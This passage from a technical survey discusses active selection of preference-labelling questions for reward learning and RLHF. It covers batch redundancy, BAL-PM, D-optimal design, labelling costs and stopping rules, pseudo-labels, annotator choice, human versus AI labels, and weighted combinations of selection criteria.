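Predicted reward gaps are closer to what the labeller's answer depends on, but two different questions, such as one about collisions and one about speed, might both have a predicted gap of 1. Comparing the gaps predicted by each member of the ensemble is more informative, because two questions are redundant for the ensemble when each member favours the same side in both. This comparison distinguishes the question with predictions of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 from the one with 0.5, 0.1, 0.9. However, two questions might look redundant only because no member has yet learned the feature that separates them.

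Embeddings are an easily computed but imperfect guide to whether two questions are redundant. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A request for a pasta recipe and one for tax advice have distant embeddings, but the labeller's choice in both may depend on whether they prefer a short answer to a long one. Two pairs of responses to the same recipe request could test different preferences, one for brevity and the other for accuracy.

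### Repeated prompts in language-model data

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that redundancy can ruin a selection rule. Its dataset had about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already labelled. The comparisons covered only about 14,000 posts, an average of six or seven per post. The learner requested 320 labels at a time, then retrained a set of small networks on top of a frozen language model.

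Selecting by information gain did no better than random selection on held-out Reddit data. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, and the first batch included some prompts more than ten times. If the networks are uncertain about one pair of summaries of a post, they are probably uncertain about other pairs for the same post too.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts from sparsely sampled regions of the embedding space:

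1. Compute an embedding for every prompt, and the distance from each to its 13th-nearest neighbour. This happens once.
2. Compute the information gain of every pair in the pool.
3. Take the pair with the highest sum of information gain and bonus.
4. Lower the bonus of every prompt that has the chosen prompt in its neighbourhood, then go back to step 3 until the batch is full.

The information gain stays fixed while the learner fills the batch, so only the bonus prevents repetition. With the settings in the paper, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the $n$th by $0.01/n$. The update only requires counting, so it avoids the computation needed for joint information gain.

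BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the whole dataset. The reduction on Reddit was about the same when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. BAL-PM also beat three simpler methods that avoid near-copies by adding randomness to information-gain selection.

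Melo and colleagues then removed each part in turn. Removing the bonus leaves ordinary information gain, and removing information gain leaves a method that selects only for varied prompts. Both did worse than the full method. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty did much worse, as one would expect when labellers agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

These results use real human labels, which is rare in this field, but they measure only how well a model predicts preferences. Melo and colleagues link this to better policies only in a toy problem where prompts and responses are single numbers. The bonus also depends on good embeddings, and they warn that it could favour nonsensical prompts if the embeddings of these prompts are widely scattered. None of their comparison methods limited each batch to one pair per prompt. That rule would remove exact repeats with almost no computation,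 and testing it would show how much of the saving depends on the embeddings.

### Optimal design across prompts

BAL-PM needs a separate bonus because its uncertainty score doesn't change until the answers arrive. The classical experimental design score in Stanford's slides, $\log(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x)$, can change within a batch. Asking about the feature difference $x$ shrinks the remaining uncertainty $\Sigma$ in that direction by an amount that depends on the predicted probability $p$, not on the answer.

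A question with $p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x=1$ scores $\ln 2=0.69$. Once it is in the batch, a copy scores $\ln 1.5=0.41$ and a third copy 0.29. A question in an unexplored direction for which the same quantity is 0.8 scores 0.59, so the learner would choose it over the first copy. Repeats lose value gradually under this score, whereas the DPP rules them out. Swapping a question's two options doesn't change the score. The total score of a batch is also submodular and never falls as the learner adds questions, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible total on this scale.

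*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this idea, known as D-optimal design, to language models by using the last hidden layer of the reward network as the features. It compares two versions with six other rules, including random selection, predictive entropy and BatchBALD, which estimates the joint information gain of a batch. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and chose from 20,000 candidate pairs. Existing reward models provided the labels.

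The two D-optimal versions produced the best reward models across three language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Their results also varied less between runs and improved as the batch shrank from as many as 1,000 towards 125, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

One reason for that trend may be a shortcut in how Shen and colleagues choose the batch. They calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair's weight in the full candidate set changed slightly, and take the pairs with the largest effect. That amounts to ranking pairs by

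$$p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x,$$

where $M$ is the total information in all 20,000 candidates. Two identical pairs get identical scores, so if one makes it into the batch, the other will too, unless it falls exactly at the cut-off. Also, if 1,000 candidates are copies of the same question, each scores at most 0.001, and the batch may leave that question out entirely. The shortcut favours questions that are rare in the pool, which isn't the same as favouring questions that differ from one another. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining would limit the damage.

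Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons across prompts, such as an answer about pasta against an answer about tax. This made learning more efficient under every selection rule, with the largest gain under the entropy rule. A reward model can score any two responses on one scale, but people might find cross-prompt comparisons strange and answer them unreliably, so human labellers may not provide the same benefit.

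*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a new design objective and proves a problem-specific bound on the number of labels, whereas earlier bounds covered only the worst case. It leaves open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. Batch selection is also used in related problems. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) chooses batches of training prompts by adding a diversity term to a preference for medium difficulty, and *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) uses the same form of DPP matrix, with model disagreement as the measure of quality.

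### When random selection is varied enough

Random selection rarely produces redundant questions if the pool is large and varied. A random batch of 320 from Melo and colleagues' pool would contain only three or four repeated prompts, assuming every post has about the same number of comparisons. A batch of ten would almost never contain any. Ranking by uncertainty causes most of the redundancy that BAL-PM removes, so a diversity term may only correct a problem that random selection largely avoids.

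Choosing questions for diversity alone has worked poorly in simulated control. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing PEBBLE's questions on a simulated four-legged robot, including rules that spread questions over the pool. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used ensemble disagreement because it had reliably produced the best policies in that comparison. A robot can flail in many more ways than it can walk, so covering the pool evenly probably means asking many questions about flailing.

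How much behaviour each question shows may matter more than how the questions differ. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over random selection, while the amount of behaviour shown in each question had a much larger effect.

A random selection is only as varied as its pool, however. Bıyık and Sadigh blame redundant questions for random selection's poor results on their robotics tasks. Their pool came from random actions, which often cancel each other out, so many of the trajectories were probably much alike. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines whether active selection helps at all when the current language model already supplies a varied pool.

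A diversity criterion therefore helps most when a learner ranks a repetitive pool and takes a large batch from the top. The pool is repetitive if it contains several response pairs per prompt, overlapping clips from one recording or, as with QPA's buffer of ten trajectories, only the latest behaviour of a single policy. *DUO* groups similar queries partly because on-policy clips tend to look alike. The criterion helps less if the learner retrains after every few answers or ranks only a small random sample of the pool. The method of Christiano and colleagues keeps the top tenth of a random draw, so it can't concentrate on one kind of question unless that kind is already common.

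The need for diversity also changes during training. In BAL-PM, the bonus mattered most in the early batches and less as the supply of new prompts shrank. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, because the first questions are the most informative. The learner would then also retrain most often when its scores are least reliable.

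## What a question costs

"Query cost" is often used for any of four things: the computation needed to find a question, the time a person waits for it, the time and effort they spend answering it, and the payment for that work. Retraining after every few answers keeps a learner's scores up to date, but the person may have to wait while the learner trains and searches for the next question.

Lowering one of these costs can leave another unchanged or raise it. A learner that searches all night for the next day's questions uses a lot of computation but keeps nobody waiting. A volunteer charges nothing, but a long list of confusing questions can still take up their evening. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues use "query cost" mainly for computation and waiting, because they are concerned with how long it takes to generate a question while a person is present. They add that this cost may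 never appear in an acquisition function, though it can determine which function a designer chooses.

### Computation and waiting

In their study of batches, Biyik and colleagues measured how long the learner took to produce each question. One version used information gain to search for a single question at a time, and the others chose ten at once.

| Simulated task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, in batches of ten |
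|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36 | about 3 |
| Tossing an object | 46 | about 3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 69 | about 3 |
| Swimming | 146 | about 3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | No question in a reasonable time | 3 to 4 |

A person answering ten swimming questions one at a time would spend 24 minutes waiting in total. A batch of ten takes about half a minute to prepare, and the person can answer them without a break. But the learner needs more answers to reach the same accuracy, because it chooses most of each batch using outdated information.

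Batching accounts for only part of the difference. The one-at-a-time version designed each pair of trajectories from scratch, while the batch versions picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs. If scoring that pool takes up most of the half-minute, a learner that picked single questions from the same pool would need nearly 30 seconds for each. Batching would then make choosing each question about ten times faster, and the rest of the fifty-fold difference on the swimming task would come from the ready-made pool. Biyik and colleagues accept that the comparison may be biased, but point out that a batch learner scores the pool only once for every ten questions.

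A learner can also prepare a follow-up for each possible answer while a person considers the current question. This roughly doubles the computation, and it removes the wait only if the search finishes before the person answers. A 30-second search would finish while someone spends several minutes reading two long answers, but someone who judges a short clip in four seconds would still have to wait. Contractors who work through a queue of questions prepared in advance never wait. The computation still has to be done, and it can be heavy; IDRL took 40 hours on the corridor tasks.

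### Time, effort and pay

How long a judgement takes depends largely on how much there is to watch or read. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. People took 10.7 seconds on average to compare two paintings in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), and a little under a minute to judge a chatbot's responses in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. At these speeds, ten hours of work would produce 9,000 comparisons of clips at four seconds each, but only 86 comparisons of long answers.

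Prices also vary. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report that their annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 per pair. They divided the minimum of $60,000 that a 2022 project paid crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced, which gives $1.30 to $1.55. Their figure excludes recruitment, training and software.

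Pay can be a poor measure of a labeller's time. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid online workers $1.45 to answer 20 two-way questions, based on an expected time of ten minutes, or $8.70 an hour. The questions took 26 minutes on average, so the workers earned $3.33 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage. The extra 16 minutes were unpaid, so a selection rule based only on money would not have counted them.

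A question can also tire people without taking much longer or costing more. In an image-comparison project described in *The urban right to AI* (2026), showing annotators six criteria at once increased their fatigue, and limiting each comparison to three kept them more engaged. Hard questions also take effort.

Finally, training may have to wait for annotators to answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. A method that needs a new answer before every update would be very slow at that rate.

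### When to stop asking

The simplest way to include cost in the choice of a question is to subtract it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give each question $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$ and choose the question with the highest net value,

$$\max_Q\;\big[I(Q)-c(Q)\big],$$

where $I(Q)$ is the information gain. The cost can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. They also prove a theorem about when to stop, which is as soon as the best available net value is negative.

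Suppose that the best questions at three successive steps offer 0.36, 0.20 and 0.08 bits, and that each costs the equivalent of 0.10 bits.

| Question | Information gain | Net value | Total net value if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.34 |

The learner asks two questions and stops, because the third would lower the total.

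The theorem relies on information gain having diminishing returns, which means that several questions together never yield more than the sum of their separate gains. If the best single question costs more than it yields, any list of questions does too, so looking further ahead can't reverse the decision to stop.

This argument covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a learner normally chooses its second question after hearing the first answer, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a person drinks tea and a 20% chance that the person drinks coffee, and strong and weak drinks are equally likely to be the favourite. A robot can ask for three comparisons:

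- Tea or coffee, which yields 0.72 bits.
- Strong or weak tea, which yields 0.80 bits, because a coffee drinker would answer at random.
- Strong or weak coffee, which yields 0.20 bits, because a tea drinker would answer at random.

If each question costs 0.83 bits, none is worth asking by itself, so the stopping rule has the robot ask nothing. But a robot that first asks which drink the person prefers, and then how strong it should be, gains 1.72 bits at a total cost of 1.66 bits. In this example, the rule makes this mistake only when each question costs between 0.80 and 0.86 bits, and it is probably a good approximation in most cases.

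The proof also assumes that costs stay fixed. Stopping is still right if people tire and later questions cost more, but the rule may stop too early if people get faster with practice.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users. For the cost, they used their penalty that favours questions about a single feature. They tuned its constant on 100 users so that the net value reached zero at about the point where learning levelled off. With 100 new users, the rule ended the questioning close to the point of highest total net value in all four tasks. This suggests that a cost tuned on some users works for similar ones, but it doesn't show what a person's time is worth.

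A reliable stopping rule could save a lot of work. In the batch study by Biyik and colleagues, ten people each answered 150 questions about driving, although about 70 were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly.

### Putting a price on a bit

A designer needs an exchange rate to subtract minutes or dollars from bits. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds of a labeller's time at $15 an hour, or 12.5 cents. Setting its cost at 0.10 bits means valuing a bit at $1.25. If the designer valued a bit at $2.50 instead, the cost would fall to 0.05 bits and the third question in the table would be worth asking.

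No single rate suits every question. For example, the delivery robot could gain a full bit about its two worst routes, but that bit was worth nothing. Scoring questions by the expected value of the information avoids this problem, because it measures the benefit in reward. If the value of a route is the number of minutes it saves, the question about X and Y is worth 0.22 minutes per trip, so a question that takes 30 seconds to answer has saved more time than it took by the third trip. How much labelling effort is justified therefore depends on how often the policy will be used.

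Most learned rewards have no such natural unit. A reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model predicts how often labellers will choose the better option, but not how much the improvement is worth to them. Myers and colleagues' robot asked only when an answer's value exceeded a threshold that someone had to set.

With a fixed budget, the learner can rank the questions, for example by information gain per minute, and ask them in order until the money or time runs out. This doesn't require an exchange rate between information and money or time. However, the learner may keep asking after the answers have stopped being useful.

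### Skipping questions the model can answer

Some learners receive comparisons one at a time and decide whether to have each one labelled, instead of searching a pool for the best question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses this approach for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For each prompt, the learner picks two responses and computes the uncertainty in its estimate of the difference between their rewards, based on the comparisons already labelled. It requests a label only if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

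Each question the learner asks reduces its uncertainty about similar pairs, so only a limited number of pairs can ever exceed the threshold. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is about $d/\Gamma^2$. The threshold has to be low enough that the remaining errors can't make a worse response look best. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any response that isn't the best falls short of the best one, across all prompts. A threshold of about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$ is then low enough, and the number of questions is at most about

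$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Doubling the number of features or halving the gap quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive, so the learner eventually stops querying labellers.

This guarantee is of little practical use for a language model. The learner must know $\Delta$, which is tiny when two responses are nearly equal in quality, as they often are for real prompts. The number of features is also large. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for Mistral 7B, the model Ji and colleagues based their experiments on. Even with $\Delta = 1$, the bound is about 17 million questions, but their dataset had only 62,000 pairs.

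The practical method, ADPO, uses a simpler test. It computes the reward gap implied by the language model and requests a label if the gap is below 1.5, which means that the model gives its predicted answer a probability of less than 82%. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the intention is clear from the text and the reported numbers of queries.) For the other pairs, the model trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. Like predictive entropy, the test doesn't distinguish useful questions from ones that people would answer at random.

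The table shows the average score on six standard benchmarks. The labels came from the existing dataset, so nobody answered new questions.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped part-way | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 |
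| ADPO without pseudo-labels, threshold 1.2 | 43,000 | 58.50 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than DPO with about half the labels. But DPO had nearly reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have saved most of the same labels. Skipping the confident pairs didn't help when the learner left them out of training. The gain came from training on pseudo-labels for those pairs, and all of it was on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Without that benchmark, ADPO's average would be 0.3 points below that of full DPO.

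Pseudo-labels can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained language models on mathematics problems and used each model's most common answer as the label. Performance rose and then collapsed, as wrong answers became more common and the models trained on them again. When the researchers left out the wrong pseudo-labels, training stayed stable.

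The method, CARE, trains the model on a problem's pseudo-label when one small network predicts that the label is probably right. For the remaining problems, another network predicts how much a true label would change the training signal. CARE requests true labels where the predicted change is largest and discards the rest. With true labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat training on pseudo-labels alone and came much closer to the performance of fully labelled training. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so these results may not carry over to preferences. The warning probably does, though, since ADPO never checks the pairs the model is confident about.

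### Choosing how to ask

A learner can sometimes choose the type of feedback as well as the question. In the painting study, a direct rating took 27.3 seconds, about two and a half times as long as a comparison. With five judgements for each of 1,000 paintings, ratings would take about 38 hours and comparisons about 15. But the study reports that comparisons performed about as well as ratings when there were ten per painting, which would take 30 hours. Comparisons then save 21% of the time rather than 61%, because each one provides less information than a rating.

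Asking labellers for more detail can add a lot of time or very little. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators went back over their judgements and explained their reasoning aloud, which took about five minutes per item, five times as long as the judgement itself. These explanations were the most useful data for predicting each person's later judgements. CH-Wang and colleagues instead had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked while comparing two answers, which raised the time from 419 seconds to 455, or by 9%. The increase was probably small because the annotators were already reading both answers carefully, so detail takes the least extra time when labellers give it during the first reading.

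CH-Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and paired each new version with the previous one for training. An annotated comparison produced about ten pairs on average instead of one. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs scored 169 Elo points above the one trained on ordinary comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The number of pairs wasn't the main reason, since a model trained on only one pair per annotated response, made from the original and the fully rewritten version, still scored 147 points above the one trained on ordinary comparisons.

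Giving labellers more help also raises the cost of each answer, but it can be worth it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when labellers also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Spending the same money on more unaided labels might have improved the model less.

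### Choosing whom to ask

The cost of a question depends on who answers it. Suppose a generalist charges $0.50 per answer and is right 70% of the time, while a specialist charges $5 and is right 95% of the time. Nine generalists cost $4.50, and their majority is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, so the two options are close in both cost and accuracy. But if most generalists make the same mistake, only the specialist is worth paying.

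When people's preferences differ, the choice of whom to ask also determines whose preferences the model learns. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose the person and the question together. An AI model first predicts each person's answer to every comparison from their profile. The learner can then replace a limited number of these predictions with people's real answers.

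To find the predictions most likely to be wrong, the learner consults several stronger models. Let $\hat p$ be the first model's probability that the person prefers response 1, and $\mu$ the average probability given by the stronger models. The expected squared error of the prediction is

$$s=\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\mu)\hat p^2.$$

If $\hat p=0.9$ and the stronger models also give 0.9, $s$ is 0.09. If they give 0.3, $s$ rises to 0.57. If $\hat p=0.5$, $s$ is 0.25 whatever the stronger models give. The rule can therefore find confident mistakes, which ADPO would miss, but only if the stronger models don't make the same mistakes.

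The learner multiplies this score by two weights. One favours people the designer considers especially important to the application, and the other, a fairness weight, favours people whose preferences the AI currently predicts badly. In the main setting that includes the fairness weight, correcting an error for someone with a prediction quality of 0.6 counts more than four times as much as correcting an equal error for someone at 0.9. Without such weights, a learner can score well on average while serving some people poorly.

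With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average difference in prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The method also beat random selection and an entropy-based rule. However, these policies learned from synthetic people with synthetic preferences. The method treats every answer as equally costly, so it can't account for the difference between a specialist's fee and a generalist's.

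### When AI labels cost a cent

Ding and colleagues use AI labels for every item they don't send to people. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that generating and labelling a synthetic pair costs about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. With $1,000, one could buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

One study trained three small open models on human data and on synthetic data, and measured how often an AI judge preferred the results to reference responses. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which it levelled off. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summaries. The two kinds of data also contained different prompts and responses, so the results don't isolate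 the effect of using human rather than AI labellers.

Mixing the two sources didn't help either. With a budget of $13,000, Llama-3.1-8B won 52% to 56% of summary comparisons after training on mixed data, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. But these mixtures simply combined two separate datasets. Nobody had routed the comparisons that the AI judge was likely to get wrong to people, so the result isn't evidence against routing.

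Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels to guide AI labelling. They found human-labelled pairs that their reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone had raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human labelling. Adding the human examples to the prompt gained 0.9 points over AI judges alone. Direct human labelling still achieved more, but one human label can guide many AI labels.

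The examples also raised the AI judges' agreement with verified human labels, from 75% to 93% on questions with fairly objective answers and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. People working without AI tools agreed with the verified labels 81% and 76% of the time, respectively. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, since the annotators who produced the verified labels could use search engines and AI assistants.

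When AI labels are cheap, finding a good question can cost more than getting it answered. If a machine costs $2 an hour, the 36-second search for a driving question costs 2 cents. That is little compared with $1.30 for a human answer, but it is twice the price of a 1-cent AI label. The 3 cents needed to find and label one well-chosen pair would buy AI labels for three random pairs.

However, additional AI labels soon stop helping. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study because every synthetic pair came from the same generator and the same judge. Human answers are then valuable mainly as independent evidence of where the AI judge is wrong. Some of the questions should be about randomly chosen comparisons, because asking people only about suspected mistakes would miss the others. At $1.30 per answer, a random sample of 400 comparisons would cost $520 and estimate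 the judge's rate of agreement with people to within about five percentage points.

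## Ways of combining the criteria

A designer who can measure every criterion still has to decide how to trade them off. The most informative question may be about behaviour the policy no longer produces, and the question that is quickest to answer may teach the learner very little. Designers resolve these conflicts in several ways, which can lead to different questions from the same scores.

### Four candidates, five rules

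Suppose a learner has four candidate questions, A to D, and D is nearly a copy of C. The gain is the information, in bits, that the learner expects to get if the labeller answers. The on-policy score runs from 0 to 1. An answer is usable if the labeller picks one of the two behaviours instead of giving up.

| Question | Gain (bits) | On-policy score | Chance of a usable answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
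| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

| Rule | Question chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest gain | A |
| Highest gain among questions with an on-policy score of at least 0.5 | B |
| Weighted sum of gain (divided by 0.60) and on-policy score, with equal weights | B |
| The same sum, with 0.9 of the weight on gain and 0.1 on the on-policy score | A |
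| Most usable gain per minute | C |

Usable gain per minute is 0.63 bits for C, 0.61 for D, 0.54 for A and 0.50 for B. A learner sending two questions would therefore choose C and D, although D's answer would mostly repeat C's. If it removed near-duplicates first, it would choose C and A.

### One score that covers several criteria

Some scores combine more than one criterion without any weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains the two terms of information gain as two criteria. The first term is high when the robot is unsure how the person will answer, and the second, which the robot subtracts from the first, is low when the person can answer easily. Both terms are in bits, so the designer doesn't have to choose how to weight them.

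The maximum regret rule of Wilde and colleagues also combines uncertainty, decision relevance and, to some extent, trajectory quality. It multiplies the probability of two rewards by the loss from mistaking one for the other, and each path it shows is the best one under some plausible reward.

Sometimes a single score contains a hidden weight. DeltaUCB, one of the gap-seeking rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, subtracts one response's lower bound from another's upper bound. If $\mu$ is a predicted reward and $s$ is the margin of uncertainty around it, the score is

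$$(\mu_1+s_1)-(\mu_2-s_2)=(\mu_1-\mu_2)+(s_1+s_2),$$

which is the predicted gap plus the total uncertainty. In the earlier example of this rule, the more uncertain pair won by 5.2 to 4.4 despite its smaller predicted gap. If the designer halved every margin, it would lose by 4.1 to 4.2. The width of the bounds acts as the weight on uncertainty.

*UBP2* (2026) also combines two criteria into one score: the predicted preference and the uncertainty of the reward model. It ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer instead of a random sample, to reduce the chance of missing a very informative pair. But neither part of the score penalises near-copies, and ranking the whole buffer is more likely to put many of them at the top than ranking a small sample.

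Information gain doesn't account for how long an answer takes or for difficulties that the response model leaves out, so designers usually add criteria for such factors.

### Counting a criterion twice

Information gain already favours easy questions, so a bonus for simplicity may count the same thing twice. Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one. The answer yields 0.53 bits if the labeller picks the better one 90% of the time, but only 0.03 bits if the labeller does so 60% of the time. The easier question already scores about 18 times as high. Multiplying each score by the labeller's accuracy would raise that ratio to about 27, even though the scores already reflect accuracy. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that information gain and maximum regret both lead to easy questions, so adding a simplicity bonus to maximum regret may also double-count.

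If the response model covers only the two ordinary answers, the chance that the labeller gives up has to be accounted for separately. When people give up for reasons unrelated to the reward, the learner gets no information from their giving up. The expected gain is then the gain from an answer multiplied by the chance of getting one, so it is correct to reduce B's 0.50 bits to 0.25.

But if the figure of 0.50 already allowed for people giving up, the multiplication would halve it a second time. If the gains of all four questions already included the chance of giving up, B would yield 1.00 bit per minute and C 0.70, so double counting would change the choice from B to C. A designer can avoid this by treating "can't tell" as a third possible answer in the response model and computing the information gain over all three.

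The effort a question takes is also different from how accurately people answer it. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from information gain, and they allow this cost to reflect how hard a question is to interpret. This is reasonable if the cost stands for the labeller's time and tiredness, because a person can work hard at a question and still get it right. If it stands for the risk of a wrong answer, subtracting it counts that risk twice, because information gain already includes it.

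Combining overlapping criteria can still help when each is a rough estimate. In BAL-PM, the bonus for unfamiliar prompts and the information gain both tend to be high where the learner has little data, but Melo and colleagues got worse results when they removed either one.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives question $q$ the total

$$\sum_k w_k\,s_k(q),$$

where $s_k$ is its score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. This assumes that a fixed amount of one criterion always makes up for a fixed amount of another. In the example with four candidates, the sum picks C if the weight on gain is below 0.29, B if it is between 0.29 and 0.81, and A if it is higher. The designer therefore has considerable freedom in setting the weight before the choice changes, but only because these candidates are far apart.

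Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a weighted sum to balance quality against uncertainty. The language model writes several responses to a prompt. To estimate how uncertain the reward model is, they model the plausible values of its last-layer parameters as a bell curve centred on the fitted values. The curve is narrow where a small change in the parameters would make the model fit the labels much worse. Using only the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, keeps the computation manageable.

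The learner draws a plausible reward for each response from this distribution and takes the highest-scoring response as the first option. It chooses the second option, $y$, by maximising

$$J_\alpha(y)=\alpha\,\frac{S_{\text{strong}}(y)-m_{\text{strong}}}{d_{\text{strong}}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{S_{\text{var}}(y)-m_{\text{var}}}{d_{\text{var}}}.$$

The score $S_{\text{strong}}$ is higher for responses that the reward model predicts will do well. The score $S_{\text{var}}$ is the variance in the predicted chance that the first option beats $y$. Subtracting the mean $m$ and dividing by the standard deviation $d$ across the candidates puts the two scores on the same scale. The learner selects only for strong rivals when $\alpha=1$ and only for uncertain comparisons when $\alpha=0$.

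Cercola and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used another reward model as the labeller. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted the labeller's choice on new prompts. The results for 1,400 labels are averages of three runs, shown with standard deviations, and those for 3,500 labels come from single runs.

| Weight on strong rivals, $\alpha$ | 1,400 labels | 3,500 labels |
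|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.596 ± 0.001 | 0.587 |
| 0.2 | 0.585 ± 0.008 | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | 0.597 ± 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 0.8 | 0.577 ± 0.026 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 0.593 ± 0.001 | 0.635 |
| Two ordinary samples from the language model | 0.561 ± 0.022 | 0.549 |

Every setting beat ordinary sampling, but the results give little evidence about which weight is best. With 1,400 labels, $\alpha=0.5$ beat the two extremes by 0.001 and 0.004, far less than its own variation between runs. With 3,500 labels, accuracy rose fairly steadily with $\alpha$, and the extremes differed by 0.048. This is stronger evidence, although accuracy measured on 1,000 test questions typically varies by about 0.015 by chance alone. The baseline's accuracy fell when it had more labels, which is another sign of noise.

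The evidence for a mixture was clearer in a separate problem, where the learner used comparisons to search for the lowest point of a function shaped like a curved valley. Across 38 runs, the learner needed the fewest comparisons to find that point when $\alpha=0.5$.

Standardising the scores solves the problem of different units but makes each question's rank depend on the rest of the pool. In the four-candidate example with a weight of 0.75 on gain, dividing by the largest gain selects B, while standardising selects A. Adding a fifth question with zero gain and an on-policy score of 0.9 widens the spread of the gains, so each difference in gain counts for less. The standardised sum then selects B instead of A, even though the fifth question is not chosen itself.

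Ranking questions by a weighted sum can also exclude a good compromise. If three questions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria, the third never ranks first, because it totals 0.45 under any weights that sum to 1, while one of the other two totals at least 0.5. The third would rank first if the two scores were multiplied instead.

Finally, choosing the weights takes labelled data. Melo and colleagues tried five weights for BAL-PM's bonus, from 0.0001 to 1, and settled on 0.01. Weights ten times larger or smaller still worked well, but a hundredfold change noticeably hurt performance. The same weight also worked across their datasets and language models, so another team might be able to reuse it. But they held out about 33,000 labelled comparisons for validation, more than the 24,000 that BAL-PM needed to match training on the full dataset. A team starting without labels couldn't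 tune its weights this way without collecting many of the labels that active selection is meant to make unnecessary.

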